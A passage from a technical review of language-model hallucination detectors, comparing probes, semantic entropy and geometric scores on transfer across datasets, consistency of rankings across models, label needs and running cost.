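| Linear classifier on all layers' states | 0.831 | 0.575 | 0.871 | 0.539 |
| Linear classifier on the maximum over layers | 0.774 | 0.509 | 0.829 | 0.518 |

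CLAP's design makes little difference here. All three probes lose most of their advantage over chance, and the simplest one loses nearly all of it. The city questions probably share one form and one subject, so a probe that had learned which kinds of question are difficult couldn't use that to detect hallucinations among them. The study didn't include an untrained score on these questions, so the table doesn't show whether one would have done better.

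Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, report much better transfer. Their detector is unrelated to Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe of the same name. It is a small neural network that takes the hidden states of all the question's tokens at one layer, with or without the answer's tokens. They trained it on one of four datasets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open, WebQuestions and the multiple-choice set MMLU-Pro) and tested it on the others with Qwen2.5-7B. They used layer 19 for every pair of training and test datasets, because choosing the layer on the new dataset would have used that dataset's labels.

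Most of the transferred AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector used only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also used the answer. Semantic entropy with the same model scored 0.74 to 0.81 on the four datasets, so a transferred detector that uses the answer can compete with it and may often beat it. However, the highest scores in both transferred ranges could come from the detector trained on all four datasets together, which has already used labelled examples from every test set.

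Three of these four datasets contain short factual questions that the model answers from memory, so moving a probe between them is a small change. The training sets are also large, with TriviaQA alone supplying about 31,000 labelled answers for training and testing. The results of Suresh and colleagues show what can happen when the new questions are more specialized. As Lee and colleagues note, Orgad and colleagues had already found in 2025 that hidden-state detectors fail to generalize across datasets without new labels.

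### Why a probe's direction changes

The mean-shift study offers a geometric explanation. Lee and colleagues compared the mean shifts for TruthfulQA, HaluEval's dialogues and FaithDial, and found that their directions were close to perpendicular. The absolute cosine between two datasets' directions averaged 0.12 and never exceeded 0.154, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same line. Two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions would average only 0.013, so the datasets' directions aren't wholly unrelated.

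A simplified model gives an idea of what this costs. Suppose the hidden states are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, and the two class means are $d$ standard deviations apart. A detector that projects onto a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the true mean shift has

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the study, $d$ is about 1.5, which gives 0.86 for the correct direction. With a cosine of 0.12, the AUROC falls to 0.55. It could also be 0.45, because the published cosines are absolute values and the transferred direction might point the wrong way. Real hidden states spread unevenly, so a trained probe can do better or worse than this.

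The same formula explains why training on several datasets can help. If two datasets have perpendicular mean shifts of equal length, a direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and the AUROC is 0.77 on both. A probe trained on only one of them would get 0.86 on that dataset and 0.50 on the other. This fits the strong results that Bhatnagar and colleagues got from training on all their datasets together.

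Lee and colleagues tested their idea that the datasets contain different types of hallucination by splitting TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and computing the mean shift in each. The cosine between the two shifts was 0.85, about seven times the value between datasets. However, both halves have the same authors and format. A shared difference in style between right and wrong answers would produce the same high cosine, so the test can't show which explanation is correct. The study's results for generated answers had already suggested that authorship matters.

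They also report a correlation of 0.86 between the cosine and the AUROC of direct transfer. This correlation comes from six transfers among three datasets, and the cosine is the same in both directions, so each model has only three distinct cosine values. That is too few to establish how closely the cosine predicts transfer.

Some labels from the new dataset help, but they don't restore the original performance. With 500 labelled examples from the target dataset, Mistral-7B's transferred probes averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Lee and colleagues call this a rapid recovery, although a gap of 0.23 remained. They don't compare the adapted probes with new ones trained only on the 500 examples, so it isn't clear that the old data helped.

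Probes are still useful in some cases after adaptation. The two adapted probes scored 0.69 and 0.72 on TruthfulQA, and 0.64 and 0.68 on FaithDial. Self-evaluation, the best training-free method in the study, averaged 0.62 and 0.55 on those datasets over three models. On HaluEval's dialogues, however, self-evaluation averaged 0.81, while the adapted probes scored 0.74 and 0.75.

### What a trained detector measures far from home

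If what a probe learns about one dataset doesn't carry over, successful transfer must depend on something else, which Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, suggest is the consistency of the model's answers. They trained ten small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The training adjusted the language model as well as fitting a linear probe, so their method is more powerful than a probe on fixed hidden states.

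For each question they computed two quantities from the probabilities that the original model gave to the $M$ options. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Consistency is

$$C=1-\frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.03. The consistency is 0.71 whether or not the favored option is correct, but the accuracy is 0.91 if it is correct and 0.03 if it isn't. Confident errors therefore separate the two quantities.

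The questions came from medical exams (MedMCQA), a broad academic set (MMLU-Pro) and a set of arithmetic problems. Yax and colleagues kept whole topics out of the training data and tested on those. Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 on the held-out topics. For Qwen3.5-9B, they give these correlations:

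| Test questions | Trained confidence and accuracy | Trained confidence and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, held-out medical topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, held-out level of difficulty | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the detector tracks consistency more closely than accuracy, even though it was trained to predict accuracy. It gives high confidence to many questions on which the model reliably picks a wrong option, and it never predicts an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. On arithmetic, it tracks accuracy almost perfectly. The held-out arithmetic problems lie between the training problems in difficulty, so its training data included very similar ones.

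When Yax and colleagues applied detectors trained on arithmetic to medical or academic questions, the detectors switched to tracking consistency. Detectors trained on the medical or academic sets tracked consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic. Across all 38,581 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as questions got farther from the nearest training questions. Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training than accuracy tracking, and it persisted when the researchers placed the probe in the middle of the network, where accuracy tracking largely disappeared.

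This would explain why a transferred ICR Probe often performs about as well as semantic entropy. Far from its training data, a probe may estimate roughly what sampling measures directly, so its main remaining advantage would be that it needs only one answer. Like sampling, it would also miss errors that the model makes consistently. Bhatnagar and colleagues say their detector has a similar limit, since it can't detect systematic errors learned from incorrect training data.

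The explanation is still tentative for ordinary probes, because Yax and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions answered without written reasoning, and their detectors did not have access to the model's answer. A probe that reads the hidden states of a finished answer has more information and might still predict accuracy to some extent on questions unlike those it was trained on.

### What a training-free score must carry over

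A training-free score has no learned weights, but its settings can still fail on new data. For a score computed from hidden states, one setting is which layer to use. In Yeats and colleagues' tests of the LLM-Check hidden score, the best layer for multiplication was far from the best one for history or counting. EigenScore is usually computed from the middle layer, which avoids the choice, but another layer may work better.

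The orientation must carry over as well. Semantic entropy and EigenScore have a natural orientation, since more disagreement should mean more errors, but single-pass scores don't, as the conflict between LLM-Check and D²HScore shows. An operator can check the orientation with labelled answers, but a weak score needs more than a handful. If the true AUROC is 0.60 and the operator has 20 labelled answers, half of them wrong, the measured AUROC will fall below 0.5 about 22% of the time, and the operator will choose the wrong orientation. With 50 labelled answers, the error rate is about 11%.

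The threshold is the setting most likely to fail on a new dataset, and transfer tables based on AUROC don't show this failure. Suppose right answers score 1 and 2 and wrong answers score 3 and 4 on one dataset, while on another, right answers score 5 and 6 and wrong answers score 7 and 8. The AUROC is 1 on each dataset, so the score seems to transfer perfectly. But a threshold of 2.5, which is ideal on the first dataset, flags every answer on the second. If the system receives both kinds of question together, the AUROC over all eight answers is only 0.75.

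Semantic entropy has this problem whenever the number of acceptable answers changes. A threshold chosen on questions with one correct answer will raise too many false alarms on questions about film casts, which can have several. The hidden score has the same problem when topics differ in their typical volume, as Yeats and colleagues found for history and multiplication.

Resetting a threshold takes more labels than checking a score's orientation. To allow false alarms on 5% of correct answers, an operator could take 100 correct answers from the new dataset and set the threshold at the fifth-highest score. The true false-alarm rate could still be anywhere from about 2% to 10% by chance. A probe needs the same labels to set its own threshold.

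### How many labels a probe needs

A probe has thousands of inputs, so a small training set leaves most of its weights undetermined. With 60 training answers and 3,000 inputs, a linear classifier can almost always perfectly separate the answers labeled right from those labeled wrong, even if the labels are random. Its training accuracy therefore doesn't show how well it will do on new answers.

OpenHalDet contains a small-data comparison, almost by accident. To measure running costs, Li and colleagues ran the detectors with Llama-3.2-3B on at most 100 examples from each of four datasets: ARC-Challenge, CoQA, GSM8K and the programming set MBPP. The cost table also lists an average AUROC for each detector. For comparison, the last column here averages the full benchmark's results for question answering (counted twice), mathematics and code. This matches the mix of tasks but covers more datasets:

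| Detector | Trained on correctness labels | At most 100 examples per dataset | Full benchmark, same mix of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.583 | 0.754 |
| PRISM | Yes | 0.682 | 0.721 |
| EigenScore | No | 0.731 | 0.682 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.773 | 0.659 |
| Length-normalized entropy | No | 0.815 | 0.701 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.644 | 0.603 |

SAPLMA leads EigenScore by 0.07 in the full benchmark but trails it by 0.15 in the small runs. Too few training labels would explain this reversal, since the benchmark's usual split leaves the probes about 60 answers for training in the small runs.

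But the same split leaves only about 20 answers per dataset for testing, so the figures are very unreliable. Under OpenHalDet's orientation rule, a useless detector would average about 0.61 on balanced test sets of that size, so SAPLMA's 0.583 is no evidence that it detected anything. The gap between SAPLMA and EigenScore is less than two standard deviations if their errors are independent.

The training-free scores also rose in the small runs, which is another reason for caution. Perplexity can't benefit from having fewer labels, yet it is 0.11 higher. The four datasets may be easier than the full mix, or the small samples may have raised the scores by chance, or the choice of orientation may have raised them. Whatever the cause, it probably affected EigenScore too, so its 0.731 in these runs is no evidence that it scores that high in general. The runs are also only weak evidence that SAPLMA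 needs more than about 60 labels.

The cost table also lists a detector, "SEP-SE", which uses five extra answers per question and so appears to be a true semantic entropy probe. It scored 0.734, well above SAPLMA. Entropy may be easier than correctness to learn from a few dozen questions, as Kossen and colleagues would predict, but this is uncertain because the test sets are the same tiny ones.

Lee and colleagues tested label efficiency more directly, on prewritten answers. With 200 labels or fewer, a restricted probe worked best. It finds three directions in the hidden state that are related to the labels and fits a classifier to the values along them. With 500 or more labels, logistic regression on the whole hidden state was better. The restricted probe has far fewer weights to fit, which helps when labels are scarce, but it discards information that is useful when the training set is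 larger.

A stronger penalty on large weights also helps, and it needs no extra labels. Lee and colleagues raised the average AUROC of a best-layer logistic probe from 0.935 to 0.957 on the instruction-tuned versions of their three models by replacing a common default penalty with a much stronger one. Those probes had thousands of training examples. Overfitting is a greater danger with a few hundred, so an operator should choose the penalty by cross-validation.

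The number of labels a probe needs depends on the dataset, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu's contrasting results on HaluBench and RAGTruth show. For short factual answers, a few hundred labels may give most of a probe's benefit, since Phillips and colleagues' probe nearly matched OpenHalDet's SAPLMA on TriviaQA with far fewer labels.

An operator who moves to a new dataset needs some labels even for a training-free score, to check whether it works there. With 200 wrong and 200 right answers, sampling error typically shifts the measured AUROC by about 0.03, so the measurement is accurate enough to reject a detector that barely beats random guessing. The same 400 answers can also train a probe. In five-fold cross-validation, the operator trains on 320 of them, tests on the other 80, and repeats this until every answer has been tested once. The operator can then compare a new probe directly with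 the training-free scores on the new dataset without labelling more answers.

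## Whether the ranking holds across model families and sizes

A detector chosen on one open model is usually a reasonable choice on another, but often not the best one. In most tests so far, the better supervised probes stay near the top and EigenScore stays near the bottom. The order among the probes changes from model to model, as does the best label-free score.

An operator who switches models has to retrain any probe, because hidden states differ in length between models (4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B) and a given entry has no shared meaning across them. A good result on one model is still evidence for the method, even though the fitted weights can't be reused on another.

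### Four models in one benchmark

Li and colleagues ran every detector on four models. These are the average AUROCs over their eight question-answering datasets:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| MIND (here trained on correctness labels) | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |
| PRISM | 0.820 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.710 |
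| "SEP" (described as a correctness probe) | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| EigenScore | 0.620 | 0.645 | 0.594 | 0.598 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for the same order, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. The benchmark has 17 scores, counting two versions of SelfCheckGPT. Over all 17, the correlation between two models' rankings ranges from 0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B to 0.88 for the two Qwen models. EigenScore ranks between 13th and 15th on every model.

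The best detector on one model can still be a mediocre choice on another. PRISM leads on Llama-3.1-8B, but it scores 0.07 below the best detector on each Qwen model, even when retrained for that model. SAPLMA is never more than 0.043 below the best detector, and MIND is never more than 0.055 below it.

The "SEP" seems to be the least stable probe, falling from 0.810 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.648 on Qwen3-8B, but its row may mix two different detectors. On SQuAD, the other three probes in the table score at least 0.80 with every model. The "SEP" scores 0.88 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.86 with Qwen3-14B, but only 0.65 with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.62 with Qwen3-8B. With Llama-3.2-3B, it is also within 0.02 of semantic entropy on six of the eight datasets, as a probe trained to predict semantic entropy might be. The benchmark's cost table, which covers that same model, lists such a probe as "SEP-SE". If the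 Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B scores come from this version, the fall doesn't show how well a correctness probe carries over to other models. This is a guess that someone with the code could check.

Among the scores that need no labels, perplexity ranks first on both Llama models, though only narrowly on the smaller one. Self-evaluation ranks first on both Qwen models. Its lead over perplexity on Qwen3-8B is 0.10, but this falls to 0.05 without HotpotQA, which has a tiny test set.

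Detectors that compare sampled answers do worse on the Qwen models than on the Llama models. Six of them, including EigenScore, semantic entropy and both versions of SelfCheckGPT, average 0.67 and 0.69 on the Llama models and 0.61 on each Qwen model. These averages leave out length-normalized entropy because its published results for Qwen3-8B are identical to perplexity's on seven of the eight datasets. Li and colleagues' code uses the main answer's token probabilities when the samples' probabilities are missing, which would explain the match.

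Phillips and colleagues found a similar weakness with another Qwen model. On TriviaQA, their correctness probe beat semantic entropy with Qwen3-4B (0.888 against 0.844), but lost to it with Llama-3.2-3B, as described earlier, and with Ministral-8B (0.750 against 0.823). The two tied at 0.752 with Gemma-3-4B. Each test had only 150 questions, so none of these leads is certain on its own.

Phillips and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to confident errors. Many of that model's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, and some of those answers were wrong. The probe gave these answers varying risk scores, often higher for the wrong ones. This is some evidence that a probe can detect errors the model repeats in every sample, although they show it in a plot and don't give an AUROC for those questions alone.

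### Llama-3.3-70B

Li and colleagues also ran Llama-3.3-70B on seven datasets, five of which test question answering (ARC-Challenge, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, SQuAD and HaluEval-QA). These are the averages over those five, with Llama-3.1-8B on the same datasets for comparison:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| MIND | 0.812 | 0.823 |
| PRISM | 0.844 | 0.817 |
| SAPLMA | 0.848 | 0.798 |
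| Perplexity | 0.779 | 0.748 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.736 | 0.748 |
| EigenScore | 0.649 | 0.665 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.762 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.631 |

The probes are still ahead, though most of them do no better with the larger model. SelfCheckGPT-NLI loses the most. Its AUROC falls on all five datasets, by between 0.04 on TruthfulQA and 0.20 on TriviaQA.

On ARC-Challenge, perplexity scores 0.811 and the best probe, PRISM, scores 0.816, so labels would add almost nothing. SAPLMA scores only 0.682. A model of this size probably gets few of these questions wrong, which makes all three figures uncertain. Labels help much more on SQuAD and TruthfulQA, as they did with Llama-3.1-8B. The best probe beats perplexity by 0.18 on each.

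EigenScore does best on HaluEval-QA, where its 0.790 is close to SAPLMA's 0.801. Perplexity scores 0.803 on the same answers without any extra samples.

### Probes on twelve and 25 models

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested probes on a wider range of models, from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini to Qwen2.5-72B. They took DRIFT's inputs from the same relative depths in every model, 60% to 85% of the way through the layers. On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both average 0.879 over the twelve models, while SelfCheckGPT-NLI averages 0.557. SAPLMA beats SelfCheckGPT-NLI with every model on both HaluBench and TruthfulQA.

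Model size makes little difference on HaluBench, where DRIFT scores 0.900 with both Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-72B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that all twelve models are within 0.07 of the typical result, but a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek scores 0.774, 0.105 below the mean. On TruthfulQA, larger models tend to do better. SAPLMA's score rises from 0.656 with Llama-3.1-8B to 0.751 with Llama-3.3-70B, and reaches 0.874 with Qwen2.5-72B.

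In these tests, other models wrote at least some of the answers. The results therefore show that probes can separate the same right and wrong texts using many models' hidden states, but they are weaker evidence that a probe will catch each model's own mistakes. SelfCheckGPT-NLI also has the handicap described earlier.

Lee and colleagues report a steadier rise with size, over 25 models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They again used paired examples, so every model read the same prewritten answers. These are AUROCs for a logistic probe at the best layer of some of the instruction-tuned models:

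| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval dialogue | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.865 | 0.926 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.912 | 0.948 | 0.942 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.959 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.890 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.970 | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.969 |

On the HaluEval dialogues, the AUROC falls slightly from Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-32B and from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-70B, although Lee and colleagues call the increase with model size monotonic.

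The rise doesn't appear in Li and colleagues' results, where each model generated its own answers. SAPLMA scores 0.05 lower with Llama-3.3-70B than with Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.07 lower with Qwen3-14B than with Qwen3-8B. Both patterns could be real. False statements from a fixed set should be easier to detect in a larger model because it encodes more knowledge. But the errors it still makes are those the extra knowledge didn't prevent, and they may be harder to detect. The paired-example curve therefore may not predict how well a probe will work on a larger model's own answers.

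The best layer also changes with the model family. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it was layer 12 to 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, so neither the layer number nor the relative depth transfers from one model to the other. To avoid choosing a single layer, their LayerMix method ranks the layers by cross-validation on the training data, trains a probe on each of the top five and averages the five predictions. LayerMix's mean score was 0.954 over their three main models, compared with 0.952 for the single layer that turned out best.

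### Small and compressed models

Operators often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 so that a model fits on a phone or a cheap graphics card. This changes the hidden states slightly, which could make detectors that depend on them less accurate.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of 400 prewritten answers. Linear probes at the best layer scored between 0.904 and 1.000, and EigenScore scored between 0.433 and 0.529. As Aiersilan points out, EigenScore had no access to the supplied answers, so the gap isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

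The perfect scores are also doubtful. They come from a synthetic set built from 78 facts, with one true and one false statement for each, but the set contains 200 true statements, so some almost certainly repeat. A random split would then put copies of the same statement in both the training and test data.

The TruthfulQA results are more useful. Aiersilan's linear probes scored 0.904 to 0.915, compared with 0.949 to 0.953 for Lee and colleagues' probes on the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which they apparently did not compress. Compression may account for some of the difference, but Lee and colleagues also had ten times as many examples. Aiersilan didn't run the uncompressed models, so the study can't separate the two causes. It does show that probes can work well at 4 bits, and so do the results of Hussain and Kantarcioglu, who compressed their models in the same way. Their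 one failure was Qwen3-32B, which produced invalid hidden states on TruthfulQA until they switched to 8 bits.

Aiersilan also tried a training-free, single-pass score, the entropy of the last token's attention weights. At the first layer, it scored 0.866 to 0.941 across model families on HaluEval-QA. On the other three datasets, the best attention score from any of the three layers tested was 0.774. Aiersilan attributes the HaluEval-QA result to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer. But attention at the first layer depends only on which tokens are present and where, because no earlier layer has combined any information, so the score may reflect the wording or length of HaluEval's answers.

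The most alarming claim about rankings comes from an audit of two small, compressed models. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, gave 200 TriviaQA questions to 4-bit versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B and compared four detectors:

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with sampled answers | 0.836 | 0.873 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.723 | 0.856 |
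| Score from token probabilities | 0.718 | 0.887 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 | 0.892 |

The rank correlation between the models is −0.80, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts." But with only four detectors, two random rankings would have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. The paper acknowledges that only 12 of Llama's answers and 5 of Qwen's were labeled correct. All four Qwen scores are within 0.04 of each other, while their confidence intervals are 0.13 to 0.24 wide.

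The labels are probably wrong. They give Llama-3.2-3B an accuracy of 6%, whereas Phillips and colleagues found about 64% for the same model on the same dataset. Compression is unlikely to cause such a large drop. Mittal and Mittal labelled answers mainly by exact match with a reference, which can mark a correct answer as wrong because it contains extra words.

If the true accuracy was near 64%, about 62% of the answers labelled wrong were right. The earlier formula for random labelling errors then implies that even a perfect detector would score about 0.69. Word overlap scored 0.836 with Llama, so the labelling errors must be related to the detector's score. Short answers could produce this relation, because they match the reference more often and resemble each other more. The audit therefore doesn't outweigh the positive correlations in Li and colleagues' much larger test.

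### Very large and closed models

The evidence on geometric scores comes almost entirely from small models. Raimondi and colleagues tested D-Score and the LLM-Check hidden score only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the independent re-tests of the hidden score used models of the same size. Both large benchmarks include EigenScore results at 70 billion parameters, but from the same model, Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested only probes and SelfCheckGPT-NLI on their one larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. Supervised probes have been tested on a wider range of sizes, with Han and colleagues using models of up to 405 billion parameters.

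Neither a probe nor a geometric score can run on a closed model whose provider doesn't expose its hidden states. Running the closed model's text through an open one doesn't reveal the hidden states of the model that wrote it. SelfCheckGPT-NLI needs only text, so it could run on a closed model, but neither large benchmark includes one. Its average AUROC varied by 0.11 across Li and colleagues' four main models, so its result on an open model is a poor guide to how well it would do on a closed one.

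## What each detector costs to run

When a detector generates extra answers, that step takes most of its compute. Supervised probes and single-pass geometric scores don't generate extra answers, so they run at similar speeds. Unlike probes, geometric scores need no labelled data or training.

A detector can add four kinds of work. The model may have to generate extra answers. The software may have to copy out hidden states, which the model computes anyway. The detector then has to compute a score from the answers or hidden states. A probe also needs labelled answers and training, once per model and again if the questions change too much for the old probe to work.

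### Time per 100 questions

Li and colleagues took their timings in the small Llama-3.2-3B runs described earlier, on one H800 graphics processor (GPU). These are averages over the four datasets:

| Detector | Extra outputs per question | Seconds per 100 questions | Final scoring, ms per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 | 0.06 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 | 0.76 |
| SAR | 5 answers | 5.1 | 55.89 |
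| MIND | 0 | 84.3 | 4.38 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 verdict | 173.9 | 0.20 |
| EigenScore | 5 answers | 433.7 | 7.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 5 answers | 441.1 | 50.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 answers | 443.8 | 74.02 |
| SEP | 5 answers | 452.9 | 0.87 |

EigenScore and semantic entropy take almost 100 times as long as perplexity, and nearly all of that time is spent generating the five extra answers, which total 224 tokens per question on average. At EigenScore's total running time, that is about 52 tokens per second, which is slow for such a small model and suggests that the software generated the answers one at a time.

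Using a geometric formula instead of an entailment model hardly changes the total running time. Semantic entropy takes 4.4 seconds per question, and final scoring with the entailment model accounts for 74 milliseconds of that, less than 2%. EigenScore's final scoring, which uses a log-determinant, takes 8 milliseconds.

The SEP is last in the table although it needs no sampling once trained. Its 452.9 seconds include generating the five answers per question used to produce its training labels. Once trained, it takes 0.87 milliseconds to score an answer, about the same as SAPLMA.

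The table lists only 5.1 seconds for SAR, which weights the uncertainty of the sampled answers by how relevant they are to each other. It lists the same five extra answers and 224 tokens for SAR as for EigenScore, so the SAR run probably reused stored answers without counting the time to generate them. With that time included, SAR would take about 440 seconds, like the other sampling methods.

Self-evaluation could take much less time than the 173.9 seconds measured. Its score is the probability of the verdict "false", which the model can compute in one step, but in these runs the model generated 68 tokens per verdict. Short responses stating the model's confidence averaged only 3.2 tokens and took 10.9 seconds per 100 questions.

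### The cost of the whole job

The hundredfold gap leaves out the original answer, which the system has to generate with or without a detector. If that answer costs as much as one sample, the job without sampling costs one unit and the job with five samples costs six. More generally, if each sample costs $r$ times as much as the original answer and scoring costs $s$, the total for $N$ samples is

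$$C=1+Nr+s.$$

In Li and colleagues' timings, EigenScore's five sets of answers took 433.7 seconds, or about 87 seconds per set of 100. Adding 87 seconds for the original answers gives these totals:

| Detector | Listed time (s) | With the original answers (s) | Compared with perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 91 | 1.0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 91 | 1.0 |
| EigenScore | 433.7 | 520 | 5.7 |
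| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 531 | 5.8 |

Sampling therefore makes the whole job take about six times as long. MIND's row offers some support for the 87-second figure. Its detector takes half a second, and the other 83.8 seconds may include generating the original answers, which the other rows leave out, because MIND uses hidden states from the moment of generation.

Other measurements give lower ratios. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, timed Qwen2.5-7B on 100 questions from Natural Questions. The original answers took 11.2 seconds, and six more answers per question took 19.6 seconds. Each extra answer therefore cost only 0.29 times as much as the original. An entailment model that was already loaded added 8.5 seconds, bringing the total to 3.5 times the time for the original answers alone. (Loading that model took another 16.6 seconds, but a running service does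 this only once.)

Chatterjee and colleagues report that HIDE, their single-pass score, takes about 51% less computing time than sampling methods. Sampling therefore takes about twice as long as HIDE, although generating five answers one after another should take about five times as long as generating one.

Batching probably explains much of the difference. To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes most of the time when it is producing a single answer. One read can serve several answers at once, so a GPU with spare capacity can produce six answers in little more time than one. On a busy server, however, other users' requests already fill the batch. The extra samples then displace some of those requests, and the GPU time for each sample rises back toward one unit.

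*Prompt caching* saves the most time when the prompt is long. The model can process the prompt once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for every sample. Suppose reading a long document takes four units of time and writing a short summary takes one, so a single summary takes 5 units. Six summaries take 30 units without a shared cache, which is six times as long, but only $4+6=10$ units with one, which is twice as long. For a trivia question whose prompt takes 0.1 units and whose answer takes one, six answers with a shared cache still take about 5.5 times as long as a single answer.

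*Longer answers* move the ratio back toward six, because the shared prompt becomes a smaller part of the work. They also give an entailment model more text to process. Semantic entropy compares each new answer with one member of each existing group of answers that share a meaning. Ten answers need 9 comparisons if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ, so the most uncertain questions are the slowest to score. Each comparison runs the entailment model twice, once in each direction.

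When generation is fast, scoring takes up a larger share of the total time. The entailment model accounts for about 22% of the time in Qiao and colleagues' test, but less than 2% in Li and colleagues' test, where generation was slower. Replacing it with a geometric score such as EigenScore would save a larger share of the time in Qiao and colleagues' test.

### Reading and scoring hidden states

A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B needs one vector of 4,096 numbers, which takes about 8 kilobytes at the usual precision. The LLM-Check hidden score and D-Score need every token's vector at one layer. For a 500-token text, that is about 4 megabytes, or 131 megabytes if the operator stores all 32 layers to choose among them later.

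If the serving software doesn't return hidden states, the operator has to run the finished text through the model again. This is faster than generating a new answer of the same length, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel.

The geometric formulas need far more arithmetic than a probe. Raimondi and colleagues give the cost of all the singular values that D-Score might use as

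$$O(dT^2+T^3)$$

operations for $T$ tokens with hidden states of length $d$. With $T=500$ and $d=4096$, this is about 1.1 billion, compared with 4,096 multiplications for a linear probe. But an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, or 4 trillion for the whole text. D-Score adds about 0.03% to that, or a few times more once the constants that the formula omits are included. At 4,000 tokens the share is about 0.4%, so even long texts don't make D-Score expensive relative to the model.

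D-Score can also stop early, because it counts only the singular values close to the largest. Raimondi and colleagues estimate that finding $K$ of them, with $N_{\text{it}}$ iterations each, takes about $N_{\text{it}}KdT$ operations. Ten values with ten iterations each would take about 0.2 billion operations, less than a fifth of the number needed to compute them all. The LLM-Check hidden score depends on every singular value, so it can't use this shortcut.

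Operation counts don't translate directly into time, because GPUs do large matrix multiplications much more efficiently than they compute singular values. The counts therefore can't replace timing measurements, and Li and colleagues' cost table includes neither LLM-Check nor D-Score.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured scoring times on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B, after loading the hidden states into memory:

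| Method | Time per prompt (ms) |
|---|---|
| DRIFT-logp (classifier on token probabilities) | 2.1 |
| SEP | 89 |
| SAPLMA | 111 |
| HalluShift | 222 |
| DRIFT | 1,191 |
| LT-SVD | 3,377 |

These times seem to reflect the software more than the methods. In PARALLAX, SAPLMA is a logistic regression on one vector of 8,192 numbers, which should take well under a millisecond. Li and colleagues measured 0.76 milliseconds for a larger classifier. HalluShift only compares two vectors, yet its listed time is twice SAPLMA's. DRIFT can't need the listed 4,243 megabytes of memory for one answer, since its 49,164 inputs take up about 0.2 megabytes.

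Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report 9.6 milliseconds per prompt for extracting the hidden states. This is almost exactly their 15.6-second loading time divided by the 1,634 prompts, and they describe it as a disk load in a note to their compute table. It therefore excludes the time taken to run the 70-billion-parameter model that produced the states. In the same table, they put the mean log-probability in a class that takes more compute because it needs "full model inference", although hidden states need the same inference. A live system produces both while generating the answer.

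Their estimate for SelfCheckGPT-NLI, about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model, is also doubtful. At that rate, TruthfulQA alone would take 272 GPU-hours, but they report that the full evaluation of such a model takes 18 to 24 hours on a server with eight GPUs, or at most 192 GPU-hours. They also name INSIDE as the slowest baseline, at about six hours per dataset, which is 13 seconds per prompt on TruthfulQA.

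### Labels and training

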